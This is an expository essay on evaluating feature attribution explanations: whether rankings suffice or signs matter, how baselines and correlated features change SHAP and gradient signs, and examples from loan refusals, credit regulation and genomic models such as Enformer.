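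On 1,000 images and four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE, the attribution method introduced alongside the tests, and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM came first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network. A method trained on a test should do well on it, so the averages are weak evidence that Ra-NEM's explanations are better in general, but they show that a purely ordinal explanation can identify influential pixels. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation to train a network on both scores.

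The value that replaces a removed pixel greatly affects the scores. For one classifier, Ra-NEM scored 0.466 when Møller and colleagues used zeros and 0.261 when they used a blur. But Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients ranked in the same order with zeros, blur and random noise. Comparing methods within one study therefore seems safer than comparing scores across studies that used different replacements.

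Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, object that these tests ignore the scores themselves. They shrank the bright area of a saliency map to a small spot without changing the ranking of the pixels. Both test results stayed the same, although the two maps would give a viewer very different impressions. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads brightness as an amount, but not for someone who only wants the top regions.

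Gomez and colleagues also checked whether regions with larger scores had larger effects on a bird classifier. For five common methods, the correlation was between 0.32 and 0.57 when they masked regions and slightly below zero when they revealed them. Supporters of ordering could cite these results as a reason not to trust magnitudes, but the results also cast some doubt on the orderings, since the regions a method ranks highest should tend to have the largest effects.

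They also object that half-masked images look nothing like the model's training images, so its response to them may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) adds that a high insertion score shows that certain pixels are enough to produce the output, but not that the network processes them as it did in the full image. Both points limit what the tests can establish about an ordering, and they apply equally to tests of sign that replace a feature and measure which way the output moves.

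### Rankings that survive a change in the data

Another argument for rankings is that they can stay stable when scores change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* used a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from US census data. The study kept the model fixed, replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bins, and explained the same 120 predictions before and after.

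The largest change came from using three equal-width bins with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the scores by sampling. Age's attribution moved by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. That was 59 times the change from running KernelSHAP again. Yet the typical top three features stayed the same for both SHAP and LIME. The lowest median rank correlation was 0.979, which with 12 features could mean that one feature moved two places and two others moved one place each.

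This stability is an advantage for someone who wants a shortlist. But the paper warns that reporting only the rank correlation would have hidden the change in magnitudes, and that a method that always returned the same scores would be perfectly stable without being correct. The paper also covers only one dataset, one altered feature and one type of model.

The study doesn't report whether any attributions changed sign. It ranks features by absolute value and measures the size of each change, so a move from +0.01 to −0.01 would count only as a change of 0.02. Sign changes are plausible because, with three equal-width bins, everyone younger than 41.3 gets an age of 29.2. A 40-year-old's age might raise the predicted chance of a high income before binning and lower it afterwards, while age keeps the same place in the ranking.

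### Agreement between rankings is not quality

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2021) raises a well-known objection to comparing rankings. At the time, researchers were testing whether attention weights were faithful by correlating their rankings with those of established attribution methods. They took high agreement as evidence for faithfulness and low agreement as evidence against it.

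Neely and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to measure agreement between the established methods. Without ties, this equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one. The average was 0.43 for a recurrent network and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, so the methods ordered about 71% and 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Neely and colleagues rejected agreement as a measure of quality because several rankings might be equally faithful and, without a known correct ranking, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. If agreement did measure quality, at most one of the methods could be close to ideal for the transformer.

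The correlation can also understate how similar explanations are. In an example from Neely and colleagues (2022), several explanations of a film review highlighted roughly the same words, but their average correlation was 0.01. Kendall's correlation counts every pair of words, including pairs in which neither word matters much. This is a reason to compare only the top of each ranking, although Neely and colleagues warn that it is hard to choose systematically how many features to include across different models, tasks and datasets.

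The objection to rank agreement as a measure of quality is sound, but it applies equally to sign agreement. Two methods that both give the bankruptcy −18 agree on its direction, but both are wrong if removing the bankruptcy lowers the refusal score. The objection doesn't rule out comparing a ranking with a known correct one, which Neely and colleagues explicitly allow, or testing the ranking on the model by deletion and insertion.

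## The case for counting direction as part of the explanation

Even a perfect ranking can leave someone with a false belief about a decision. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that income was one of the three factors that mattered most and that it counted against them. Income did have the third-largest magnitude, but it helped the applicant by lowering the refusal score by 12 points. Measures based on magnitude would still give this explanation a perfect score, because they ignore direction.

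The false statement could also do more harm than a wrong rank. An applicant who believed it might dispute the bank's record of their income, although it was already helping them, and neglect the debts that explain most of the refusal.

It is hard to describe a factor in ordinary prose without implying a direction. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives several computer-written explanations of a credit rating. According to one system's explanation, the amount of credit requested had the strongest influence and made a "bad" rating more likely. Another system's explanation, apparently for the same applicant, began with the statement that the model predicted a good credit risk and that the amount requested shaped this decision most strongly. Both name the same top feature, but anyone who stopped after the second explanation's opening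 would probably think the amount was a reason for the good rating, when it counted against that rating.

### Swapping the classes

For a model with two classes, a short piece of algebra shows what a magnitude ranking leaves out. Let p be the probability of refusal and q the probability of approval. Let φᵢ(p) be feature i's attribution when the method explains p. The attributions for q follow in three steps:

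1. The two probabilities sum to one, so q = 1 − p.
2. If the method is linear in the output, the attributions for a difference between two outputs are the difference between their attributions. So φᵢ(q) = φᵢ(1) − φᵢ(p), where φᵢ(1) is the attribution for a model that always outputs 1.
3. No feature can change a constant output, so φᵢ(1) = 0 and **φᵢ(q) = −φᵢ(p)**.

The gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all meet these conditions if the baseline stays the same. LIME's weights also change sign if LIME uses the same altered copies for both classes, because the intercept of its linear model absorbs the constant.

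In the loan example, an approval score would be 100 minus the refusal score:

| Feature | Explaining refusal | Explaining approval | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly debt payments | +31 | −31 | 1 |
| Past bankruptcy | +18 | −18 | 2 |
| Income | −12 | +12 | 3 |
| Length of credit history | +5 | −5 | 4 |

In a binary classifier, the explanations for the two classes have the same magnitude ranking but opposite signs, so a reader can't tell from the ranking which class a feature supports. If a programmer explained the wrong class by mistake, every sign would be reversed, but comparing magnitude rankings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

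Knowing that the bank refused doesn't tell the applicant that three of the features supported the refusal and one opposed it. The exact magnitudes would help more, because the applicant could use them to work out the signs. They add up to 66, and the applicant scored 42 points above the average, so the features with negative signs must add up to 12. Income is the only feature or combination of features that does. But with dozens of features and rounded numbers, many combinations of signs would fit, and a bare ranking doesn't give the magnitudes.

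With three or more classes, the same algebra shows that a feature's attributions sum to zero across the classes. A feature that supports one class must therefore count against at least one other, although its rank may now differ from class to class.

The result doesn't hold for every output. Many neural networks calculate a raw score for each class before converting the scores into probabilities, and the raw scores don't have to sum to a constant. Suppose a feature adds 3 to the raw score for refusal and 2 to the raw score for approval. Both signs are positive, yet the feature makes approval less likely, because the probabilities depend on the difference between the scores. A signed explanation of a raw score can therefore mislead someone who assumes a plus sign means the feature makes the class more likely.

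### An audit of a written explanation

In the credit study by Pratama and Tseng, the direction went wrong in the last step before the explanation reached the reader. Their system calculated SHAP and LIME scores, put them on a common scale and averaged them. The paper describes the averaging as using only magnitudes and discarding signs, although the prompt to the language model did include the signs.

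The applicant in the audited case was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The loan amount had by far the largest attribution, at +0.33. The venture purpose (−0.072), income (−0.057) and age (−0.009) all lowered the predicted risk. The language model's rationale omitted the loan amount and listed age, income, home ownership and the venture purpose as reasons for the high risk. Of these, it had the right direction only for home ownership.

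Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks for such text:

- **Membership:** every factor in the text was among those supplied.
- **Direction:** the text gives each factor the same direction as its attribution.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the factor with the largest attribution.

This rationale failed all three checks. It cited age, which was not among the four factors supplied, and omitted the loan amount, so a check on the names alone would also have rejected it. Replacing age with the loan amount would fix both problems, but the applicant would still read that their income raised the risk, an error that only the direction check would catch.

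Counting wrong signs gives all three reversals equal weight, although they are not equally serious. Age's attribution was about one thirty-sixth the size of the loan amount's, so getting its sign wrong hardly changes the explanation. Income's attribution was about six times as large as age's, and purpose's was about eight times as large.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's prior beliefs about credit overrode the evidence in the prompt. This could explain what the model said about the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not what it said about income, because a belief that a high income is good would have matched the attribution. Perhaps the model presented every factor it mentioned as a cause of the high risk.

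They also connect the failure to unstable signs. Across the 100 applicants whose predictions they explained with SHAP, the size of the loan relative to income had the same sign in 79% of cases, while the signs for income were split almost evenly. But these figures compare different applicants, not repeated explanations of the same one, so they don't show that any single applicant's sign is uncertain. A model in which higher income always lowered the predicted risk would produce a nearly even split if about half the applicants earned less than the baseline.

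The even split is still a good reason to report signs. Income raises the risk for about half of the applicants and lowers it for the rest, so applicants who see income near the top of a ranking can't tell which group they are in. If income lowered the risk for nearly everyone, readers could infer the direction from that general rule.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must determine whether a factor counted for or against an applicant before they can give it as a reason for refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Under the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored. The commentary adds that more than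 four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor hurt the application, and lets it write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can still infer that each item on the list counted against them, because every item is a reason for the refusal. The commentary's leniency therefore doesn't show that naming the important features is enough.

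The commentary's suggested methods for choosing reasons also depend on direction. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for either all applicants or those who only just passed. A factor on which the applicant did better than average doesn't qualify, however large the difference. Using the average for all applicants, the bank in the loan example could list debt payments, bankruptcy and credit history. If it instead listed the top three features by magnitude, it would replace credit history with income, the only feature in the applicant's favour.

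The lender therefore uses the contribution sign to select the reasons under the rule, but doesn't have to include the slope sign in the notice. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" learns that it counted against them, but not whether it was too short or too long. Most people could guess, but it would be harder with "age of automobile", another of the commentary's examples, which a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

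The choice of comparison group can change which factors qualify as reasons. Suppose the applicants who only just passed had an average of one year of credit history. Compared with that average, the applicant's two years would lower the refusal score by 1.25 points, so credit history would no longer be a reason. The commentary accepts either group, so a sign can be correct under one lawful method and wrong under another.

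Recent changes to Regulation B don't appear to affect these requirements. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises an April 2026 final rule that ended liability for policies with unintentionally discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose credit programs. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. A second rule, issued in May, removed denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders report, which is separate from what they tell applicants. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Appendix C to Part 1002*, still contained the sample refusal notices when checked in August 2026.

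The CFPB has, however, dropped its guidance on how the requirements apply to AI. Its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* includes a circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, withdrawn in May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules Policy Statements* (2025) lists a second circular, which told lenders that use AI not to rely on the CFPB's checklist of sample reasons unless those reasons were specific and accurate. Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the commentary's own requirement for accurate reasons.

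In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court had already found this explanation inadequate because she couldn't understand how the company had arrived at her score. Equal weights also don't show which facts helped her and which hurt her, although the Austrian court didn't put its objection that way.

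The information she received also suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the refusal was based on the opposite assessment. The two conflicted on the direction of the whole result, not of a single feature. The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result of the actual assessment.

The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a formula or describing every step would not be enough. The judgment allows the Austrian court to accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, but it doesn't require signs for individual features.

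Such an explanation needs to give the size of an effect as well as its sign. The loan applicant has a refusal score of 72 and needs to lower it by 22 points, to 50. If each further year of credit history removes 1.25 points, the applicant would have to wait 17.6 years. The sign of the slope correctly shows that a longer history would help, but it doesn't show that waiting is impractical.

The court said this could suffice, so other kinds of explanation may also comply. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the decision also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

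### Right variants, wrong direction

In genetics, a model can identify DNA differences that matter and still get their effects backwards. Enformer is a neural network that uses the DNA around a gene to predict how active that gene is. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse, Ng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Enformer could predict which people had a more active version of a gene. The study gave Enformer the DNA of 839 people and compared its predictions with the gene activity in samples of their brain tissue.

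Enformer's predictions had a statistically significant correlation with the measurements for 598 of the 6,825 genes. For 195 of those, about a third, the correlation was negative, so Enformer tended to predict high activity for people who had low activity. Among 184 genes for which earlier research had identified a causal DNA difference, 80 had negative correlations.

Ignoring the signs would have hidden the problem. Sasse and colleagues compared Enformer with PrediXcan, a simpler model that learns from differences between people. PrediXcan got the direction right for every gene it predicted significantly. When they ignored the signs of Enformer's correlations, both models tended to do well on the same genes. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* also found larger correlations for genes with strong genetic effects, but these correlations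 were no more likely to be positive than negative.

Signed attributions helped to trace why Enformer got some genes backwards. Sasse and colleagues changed one DNA letter at a time and recorded how Enformer's prediction changed. In 85% of the 256 genes they examined this way, five or fewer DNA differences (variants) accounted for most of the variation in the predictions. They then compared the sign of each influential variant with its association with gene activity in real people. Almost all of these variants had the wrong sign in the genes that Enformer got backwards, while the signs matched in the genes it got right. The comparison is imperfect because people inherit neighbouring variants together, and a simple association can't separate their effects.

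The error is in the model. If Enformer raises its prediction for a variant that lowers a gene's activity, a positive attribution describes Enformer correctly. A faithfulness test that changed the variant and reran the model would confirm the sign, so the study isn't evidence that attribution methods get directions wrong. It does show that researchers can use signs to find a model fault that magnitudes would miss, since the magnitudes showed only that Enformer was using variants that plausibly matter. Sasse and colleagues recommend testing future models on both the sign and the size of each effect.

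Later models predict direction better. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome on variants that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes of differences in gene activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 0.80 at distinguishing variants that raise activity from those that lower it, compared with 0.75 for an earlier model, Borzoi. With a cut-off strict enough that 90% of predicted directions were correct, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and Borzoi covered 19%.

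AlphaGenome was much better at predicting the direction of these effects than their size. The rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.50 with signs and 0.10 without them. A test based only on magnitudes would have missed Enformer's errors and most of what AlphaGenome can do.

AlphaGenome is also better than Enformer at predicting how gene expression differs between people. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, covering 300 genes. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with the measurements in 72% of them, compared with 45% for Enformer.

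Results still depend heavily on which variants researchers choose. Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, tested AlphaGenome and Borzoi on variants statistically associated with gene activity in blood. Even close to the start of a gene, the models predicted the right direction only 50.2% to 54.7% of the time. They did considerably better on variants likely to be causal. Many of the others probably just sit near the causal variant, so a wrong sign there may not be the model's mistake. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, nevertheless consider personalised prediction far from solved for disease research.

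### Does every explanation need signs?

Not every explanation needs signs. A ranking is enough for selecting features or for noticing that an X-ray model relies on the hospital's name. Even a moderator who assumed that every highlighted phrase in a post supported the flag would probably notice the mistake on reading one like "doctors have debunked this".

A rejected loan applicant will take every factor in the notice as a reason for the refusal and usually can't run the model to check. The case for counting direction is therefore strongest when people will infer a direction anyway and can't easily correct a wrong guess. An explanation can convey direction by showing a plus or minus sign for each feature, or by listing only the features that pushed towards the decision, as a refusal notice does.

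A missing sign is also different from a wrong one. Attention weights don't indicate a direction, so they don't fully explain a decision, but they can still measure something else correctly. A method that gives the bankruptcy −18 when the bankruptcy raised the refusal score is wrong about the model, even if the developer only looks at the ranking. Pratama and Tseng's audit suggests a practical reason to care about such mistakes early. The same scores can pass from a developer to a language model and then to an applicant, and perhaps only the applicant needs the sign. The bank can omit signs from the developer's chart, but it needs to store them because it can't recover them from the ranking when it writes a refusal notice.

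## The case for comparing signs only when methods answer the same question

A slope and a contribution can have opposite signs and both be correct, as in the example of the applicant with two years of credit history. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where anyone can check the attributions by hand.

Suppose a bank's approval score adds 0.4 points for every $10,000 of income and subtracts 0.5 points for every $10,000 of debt. An applicant earns $30,000 and owes $10,000, while the average applicant earns $50,000 and owes $30,000. For a feature with weight w, applicant's value x and mean m, the gradient is w, gradient times input is wx, and SHAP is w(x − m). *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives this SHAP formula for linear models with independent features.

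| Feature | w | x | m | Gradient: w | Gradient times input: wx | SHAP: w(x − m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.4 | 3 | 5 | +0.4 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Debt | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Ranked first | | | | Debt | Income | Debt |

The gradient for income is positive because earning more would raise the score. Gradient times input is positive because the applicant scores 1.2 points more than someone with the same debt and no income. The SHAP value is negative because the applicant earns less than average, which lowers the score by 0.8 points. All three statements are true, even though the signs differ.

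Rankings can also differ when methods answer different questions. With k = 2, the gradient and SHAP have a rank agreement of 1 and a sign agreement of 0, while the gradient and gradient times input have a rank agreement of 0 and a sign agreement of 1. Gradient times input and SHAP both report contributions, but they score 0 on both measures because gradient times input measures contributions from zero and SHAP measures them from the average.

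Other baselines would give other attributions. This applicant's income adds 0.4 points against a baseline income of $20,000 and nothing against $30,000. Routine data preparation can also move the baseline. If an analyst subtracts the mean from every income before training, the applicant's value becomes −2 and gradient times input becomes −0.8, the same as SHAP, even though the model's predictions need not change.

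### How much has to match

Sarpong and Commey propose the principle that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: how they represent a missing feature, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, and how they alter inputs. Otherwise, they write, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model".

Applied strictly, this rule would leave little to compare, since two methods that match on all four points should differ only through estimation error. Comparing methods that don't match can also be informative. For example, suppose a model outputs xy² − 0.4x, both inputs equal 1, and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 1/3 − 0.4, or about −0.07. SHAP averages the effect of adding x before y (−0.4) and after y (+0.6), which gives +0.10. These two methods always agree when they share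 a baseline and the model simply adds up separate feature effects, so the opposite signs here show that x and y interact.

A workable rule is to compare signs only when the methods explain the same output, measure the same kind of quantity (slope or contribution), use the same baseline and treat correlated features the same way. If the signs still conflict, a difference in the question can't explain it, so the conflict is worth investigating. For example, if two programs compute SHAP with identical settings and one scores a bankruptcy at +18 while the other scores it at −18, at least one of them has an error.

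*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* follows part of this rule by making every method in a comparison explain the same output, such as the log-odds of a logistic regression, so that the methods can't disagree merely because they explain different outputs. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) similarly argues that people who design methods should state in each paper which specific questions their method answers.

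### What the simulations found

Koenen and Wright tested how far differences like these explain the disagreement among methods for neural networks. They sorted the methods into four groups:

- Prediction-sensitive methods report slopes. They include the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
- Fixed-reference methods measure contributions from a baseline built into the method, usually zero. Gradient times input is one, and so is layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network's layers.
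- Reference-based methods, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, let the user choose the baseline.
- Shapley-based methods, such as DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, average over many baselines drawn from the data.

A small demonstration shows why the grouping matters. One feature had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and added its own value to the outcome. The gradient was close to 1 for every case. Gradient times input scores averaged about 2, while Integrated Gradients scores, with the mean as the baseline, were centred near zero. In a perfectly fitted model, moving the baseline from zero to the mean would flip the sign for every case where the feature was between 0 and 2, about 48% of cases.

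In their main simulations, Koenen and Wright generated data in which 12 features each had a separate, known effect on the outcome. They trained networks on the data, explained 1,000 test cases, and repeated this 200 times. For each feature, they correlated its attributions with its true effects across the test cases. The reference-based and Shapley-based methods did well throughout, provided the baseline suited the data. Gradient times input did almost as well when the effects were linear. The plain gradient did badly, with correlations near zero for continuous features and strongly negative for binary ones.

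They concluded that different baselines are the main cause of the disagreement. Their measure suits this claim because a correlation ignores any constant that a baseline adds to a feature's scores. For the same reason, it can't show that the signs match. Across all the bank's applicants, the income scores wx and w(x − m) have a correlation of 1, but they have opposite signs for everyone who earns something but less than the average.

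The measure also penalizes gradients even when they are correct. If income has a linear effect with a slope of 0.4, the correct gradient is 0.4 for every applicant, and a constant can't correlate with anything. The result shows that gradients don't measure signed contributions, not that they get slopes wrong.

The gradient did much better when Koenen and Wright changed the task. They generated 20 features, only half of which affected the outcome, and checked how well the ten largest magnitudes in each explanation identified that half. For linear effects and categorical features, the gradient separated the two halves almost perfectly, even in networks trained on little data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a mean baseline had nearly matched the Shapley-based methods on contributions, but did clearly worse than them on this task.

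An applicant with exactly average income gets a contribution of zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it, but the slope still shows that reliance. A method can therefore be good at showing a developer which features the model uses even if it is poor at showing applicants what counted for and against them.

The same researchers also repeated part of Krishna and colleagues' comparison on the criminal defendant data. They found the same disagreement over rankings, but for each feature, the scores from methods other than plain gradients were highly correlated. This extends the argument beyond synthetic data, although it doesn't prove that baselines caused the disagreement in that dataset. The simulations left out correlated features and interactions, which can also make methods disagree.

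### Coefficients as the correct answer

If slopes and contributions are both legitimate, a benchmark that accepts only one of them as correct will favour the methods that report it. The coefficients that Agarwal and colleagues used as the correct explanation are slopes, and their results for the home equity loans show which methods benefit:

| Method | Rank correlation | Feature agreement | Sign agreement |
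|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.076 |

The gradient scores perfectly because, in a logistic regression, the gradient of the predicted probability is the list of coefficients multiplied by a positive number, which preserves their order and signs. LIME does well because its weights here also estimate slopes.

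The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is more surprising. In a linear model, the standard method gives w(x − baseline), which couldn't match the order of the coefficients for 1,000 different people. The most likely explanation is that the benchmark used a version that doesn't multiply by the distance from the baseline and so reports an average slope. If so, even two programs called Integrated Gradients can measure different things.

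SHAP and gradient times input have equal feature and sign agreement, so they lost points for their rankings, not their signs. Their signs would match the coefficients' signs if all the features had values of zero or more and SHAP's baseline was zero, because wx then has the same sign as w. With an average baseline, SHAP would lose points for its signs too. In the income and debt example, comparing SHAP with the coefficients gives it a sign agreement of 0, although both of its scores are correct.

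The benchmark's test for cases without a correct explanation also tends to favor the gradient, because it adds a little random noise to the top features. In a linear model, the same amount of noise moves the score in proportion to the feature's weight, regardless of the applicant's income or the average income. On the home equity data, the average change in the prediction was 0.076 for the gradient and 0.045 for SHAP, not far above the 0.039 for random numbers.

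Coefficients are still a reasonable standard for slopes. A developer who wants to know what a small change in income would do should prefer the gradient to SHAP, and the benchmark supports that choice. But someone who reads the score as a measure of faithfulness in general may wrongly conclude that SHAP misdescribes a model that it describes exactly.

In *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, Guidotti (2021) proposed generating artificial classifiers whose reasons are known by design. Koenen and Wright point out that for feature attributions this means comparing methods with the classifier's gradients, and object that gradients aren't a suitable standard for methods that divide an output among the features. The Python library teex includes Guidotti's linear classifier and stores the derivatives of the classifier's formula.

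Knowing the model's formula is therefore not enough to determine the correct attribution. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that cause an outcome from those that influence the model's prediction, and judges explanations against the second. That is the right choice for judging faithfulness, since a model may rely on the wrong features. But the paper's standard is each feature's "true contribution", and in the bank's formula that contribution is +1.2 or −0.8 for income, depending on the baseline.

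### Evaluation without a known answer

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject coefficients as a standard for explanations of individual predictions. Every person's explanation is compared with the same coefficients, so the standard rewards a method for giving everyone the same explanation. In the bank example, SHAP gives income a negative attribution for an applicant who earns $30,000 and a positive one for an applicant who earns $80,000. SHAP loses a point for the first applicant because the coefficient for income is positive.

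This objection is sound for contributions but not for slopes. Another $10,000 has the same effect for both applicants, so a method that reports the same effect is correct.

Rawal and colleagues also object to tests that alter features. Besides the familiar problem of unrealistic inputs, they show that a test based on small random changes has a built-in favourite: as the changes shrink, the explanation with the best possible score becomes the gradient. Their alternative, AXE, uses only real data:

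1. Take the n features with the largest magnitudes in an explanation.
2. Find the people in the dataset who are most similar to the applicant on those features alone.
3. Check whether the model's predictions for these people match its prediction for the applicant.

If the explanation has found the features that matter, the neighbours should get the same prediction. AXE was tested on models that discriminate by race or gender but behave differently on artificial inputs, which makes SHAP and LIME attribute their predictions to a harmless feature. AXE ranked the correct explanation above the misleading one for all ten models. The test that adds noise to the top features failed to do so for three, and a companion test that adds noise to the other features failed for seven.

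AXE avoids choosing a correct answer by ignoring direction. It uses absolute values, so reversing every sign in an explanation would leave the score unchanged. In one example, SHAP gave a patient's body mass index a negative score in a diabetes prediction, and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. AXE scored the explanations at 1.0 and 0.8. These scores reflect which features each method picked, but don't show whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis.

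In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, the same group (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) raises another concern about fixed standards. They consider sets of models that perform about equally well but work differently inside. They argue that comparing explanations with an ideal answer can hide those differences, and that someone could pick a model from the set that makes false explanations look good.

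### Correlated features

Two SHAP values for the same feature can have opposite signs even when they explain the same output and start from the same average prediction. SHAP adds features one at a time and fills in values for those not yet added. The marginal (or interventional) version draws these values from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the features already added. The two versions give the same result when features are independent.

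Suppose a refusal score depends on how many credit cards applicants have and how much they owe. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the mean, with weights of −0.2 for cards and +1 for debt, so more cards slightly lower the score. People with more cards also tend to owe more, with a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on both features scores 0.8, compared with an average of 0.

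Marginal SHAP gives the cards −0.2 and the debt +1.0. Conditional SHAP gets a different score for the cards, assuming that the two features have a straight-line relationship:

1. If SHAP adds the cards first, they also suggest a debt of 0.8 above average. The expected score goes from 0 to −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, a change of **+0.6**.
2. If SHAP adds the cards after the debt, the debt has already suggested 0.8 more cards than average, for an expected score of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The actual number of cards brings it down to 0.80, a change of **−0.04**.
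3. The average of the two changes is **+0.28**.

The debt gets the remaining 0.52. The cards now appear to have raised the refusal score, although the model subtracts points for them. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for two standardised features with weights β₁ and β₂ and correlation ρ:

**φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)**

The first term is the marginal SHAP value, and the second comes from the correlation. For this applicant, the formula reduces to −0.2 + 0.6ρ, so the sign flips once the correlation exceeds one third.

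Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version is fundamentally flawed. With two features, its values average two causal explanations, one in which the cards cause the debt and one in which the debt causes the cards, and the data may support neither. Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows this with a model that outputs its first input, where conditional SHAP gives the second input credit if it is correlated with the first.

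The marginal version also has a weakness, because it runs the model on feature combinations that may not exist, such as a child under 16 with a driving licence. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem that better data or models can reduce.

The argument is convincing if the question is what the model did with each input, but people sometimes want to know what a feature reveals through related features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) supports both versions, because the conditional one spreads credit among correlated features and can expose hidden dependencies. An auditor might want this for a model that never uses gender but relies on a closely related feature.

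*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends the marginal version for loan applicants who want to see which features directly increase their chances. The marginal version is the better of the two for that purpose, but it still reports contributions rather than the effects of changing features. In the first example, it gives −0.8 for the applicant's income, even though the applicant would gain by earning more.

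*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple additive model to an AI system's predictions while randomly hiding features. Each score shows how much someone should revise their guess about the prediction after learning that feature's value. For one 30-year-old patient, a diabetes model predicted a probability of 0.235. Rule of Thumb gave age a negative score, while SHAP gave it a positive one. Both could be correct if 30-year-olds tend to get low predictions for reasons related to their age, while the model's direct use of age raises this patient's prediction. The example doesn't show that this happened, but comparing the two signs couldn't show that either method was wrong.

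Correlation makes rankings unreliable as well as signs, so replacing signs with rankings doesn't avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers two correlated features with equal effects. For any model that ranks the first above the second, an equally accurate model ranks them the other way round. Even when the effects differed by 0.10, the order flipped at rates of 0.479 and 0.337 with two versions of SHAP.

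### The same red and blue bars

A serious objection to this view is that the people who read explanations can't see which question a method answered. SHAP plots usually show positive scores as red bars and negative scores as blue ones, and other methods use the same format. Rawal and colleagues present this as an advantage of Rule of Thumb, since practitioners already know the plots. But the same patient's age then appears as a blue bar in one plot and a red bar in the other, and the colours don't show that the bars mean different things.

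User studies suggest that readers rely on the colours and pay little attention to the baseline. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), participants found colour-coding for direction and size particularly useful, although some found red for positive contributions counterintuitive. Very few found it useful to see the base value, the number SHAP measures contributions from. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants said SHAP's plots confused them very much. The plots' changing scale had misled them, because a feature could get a long bar even when every contribution was small.

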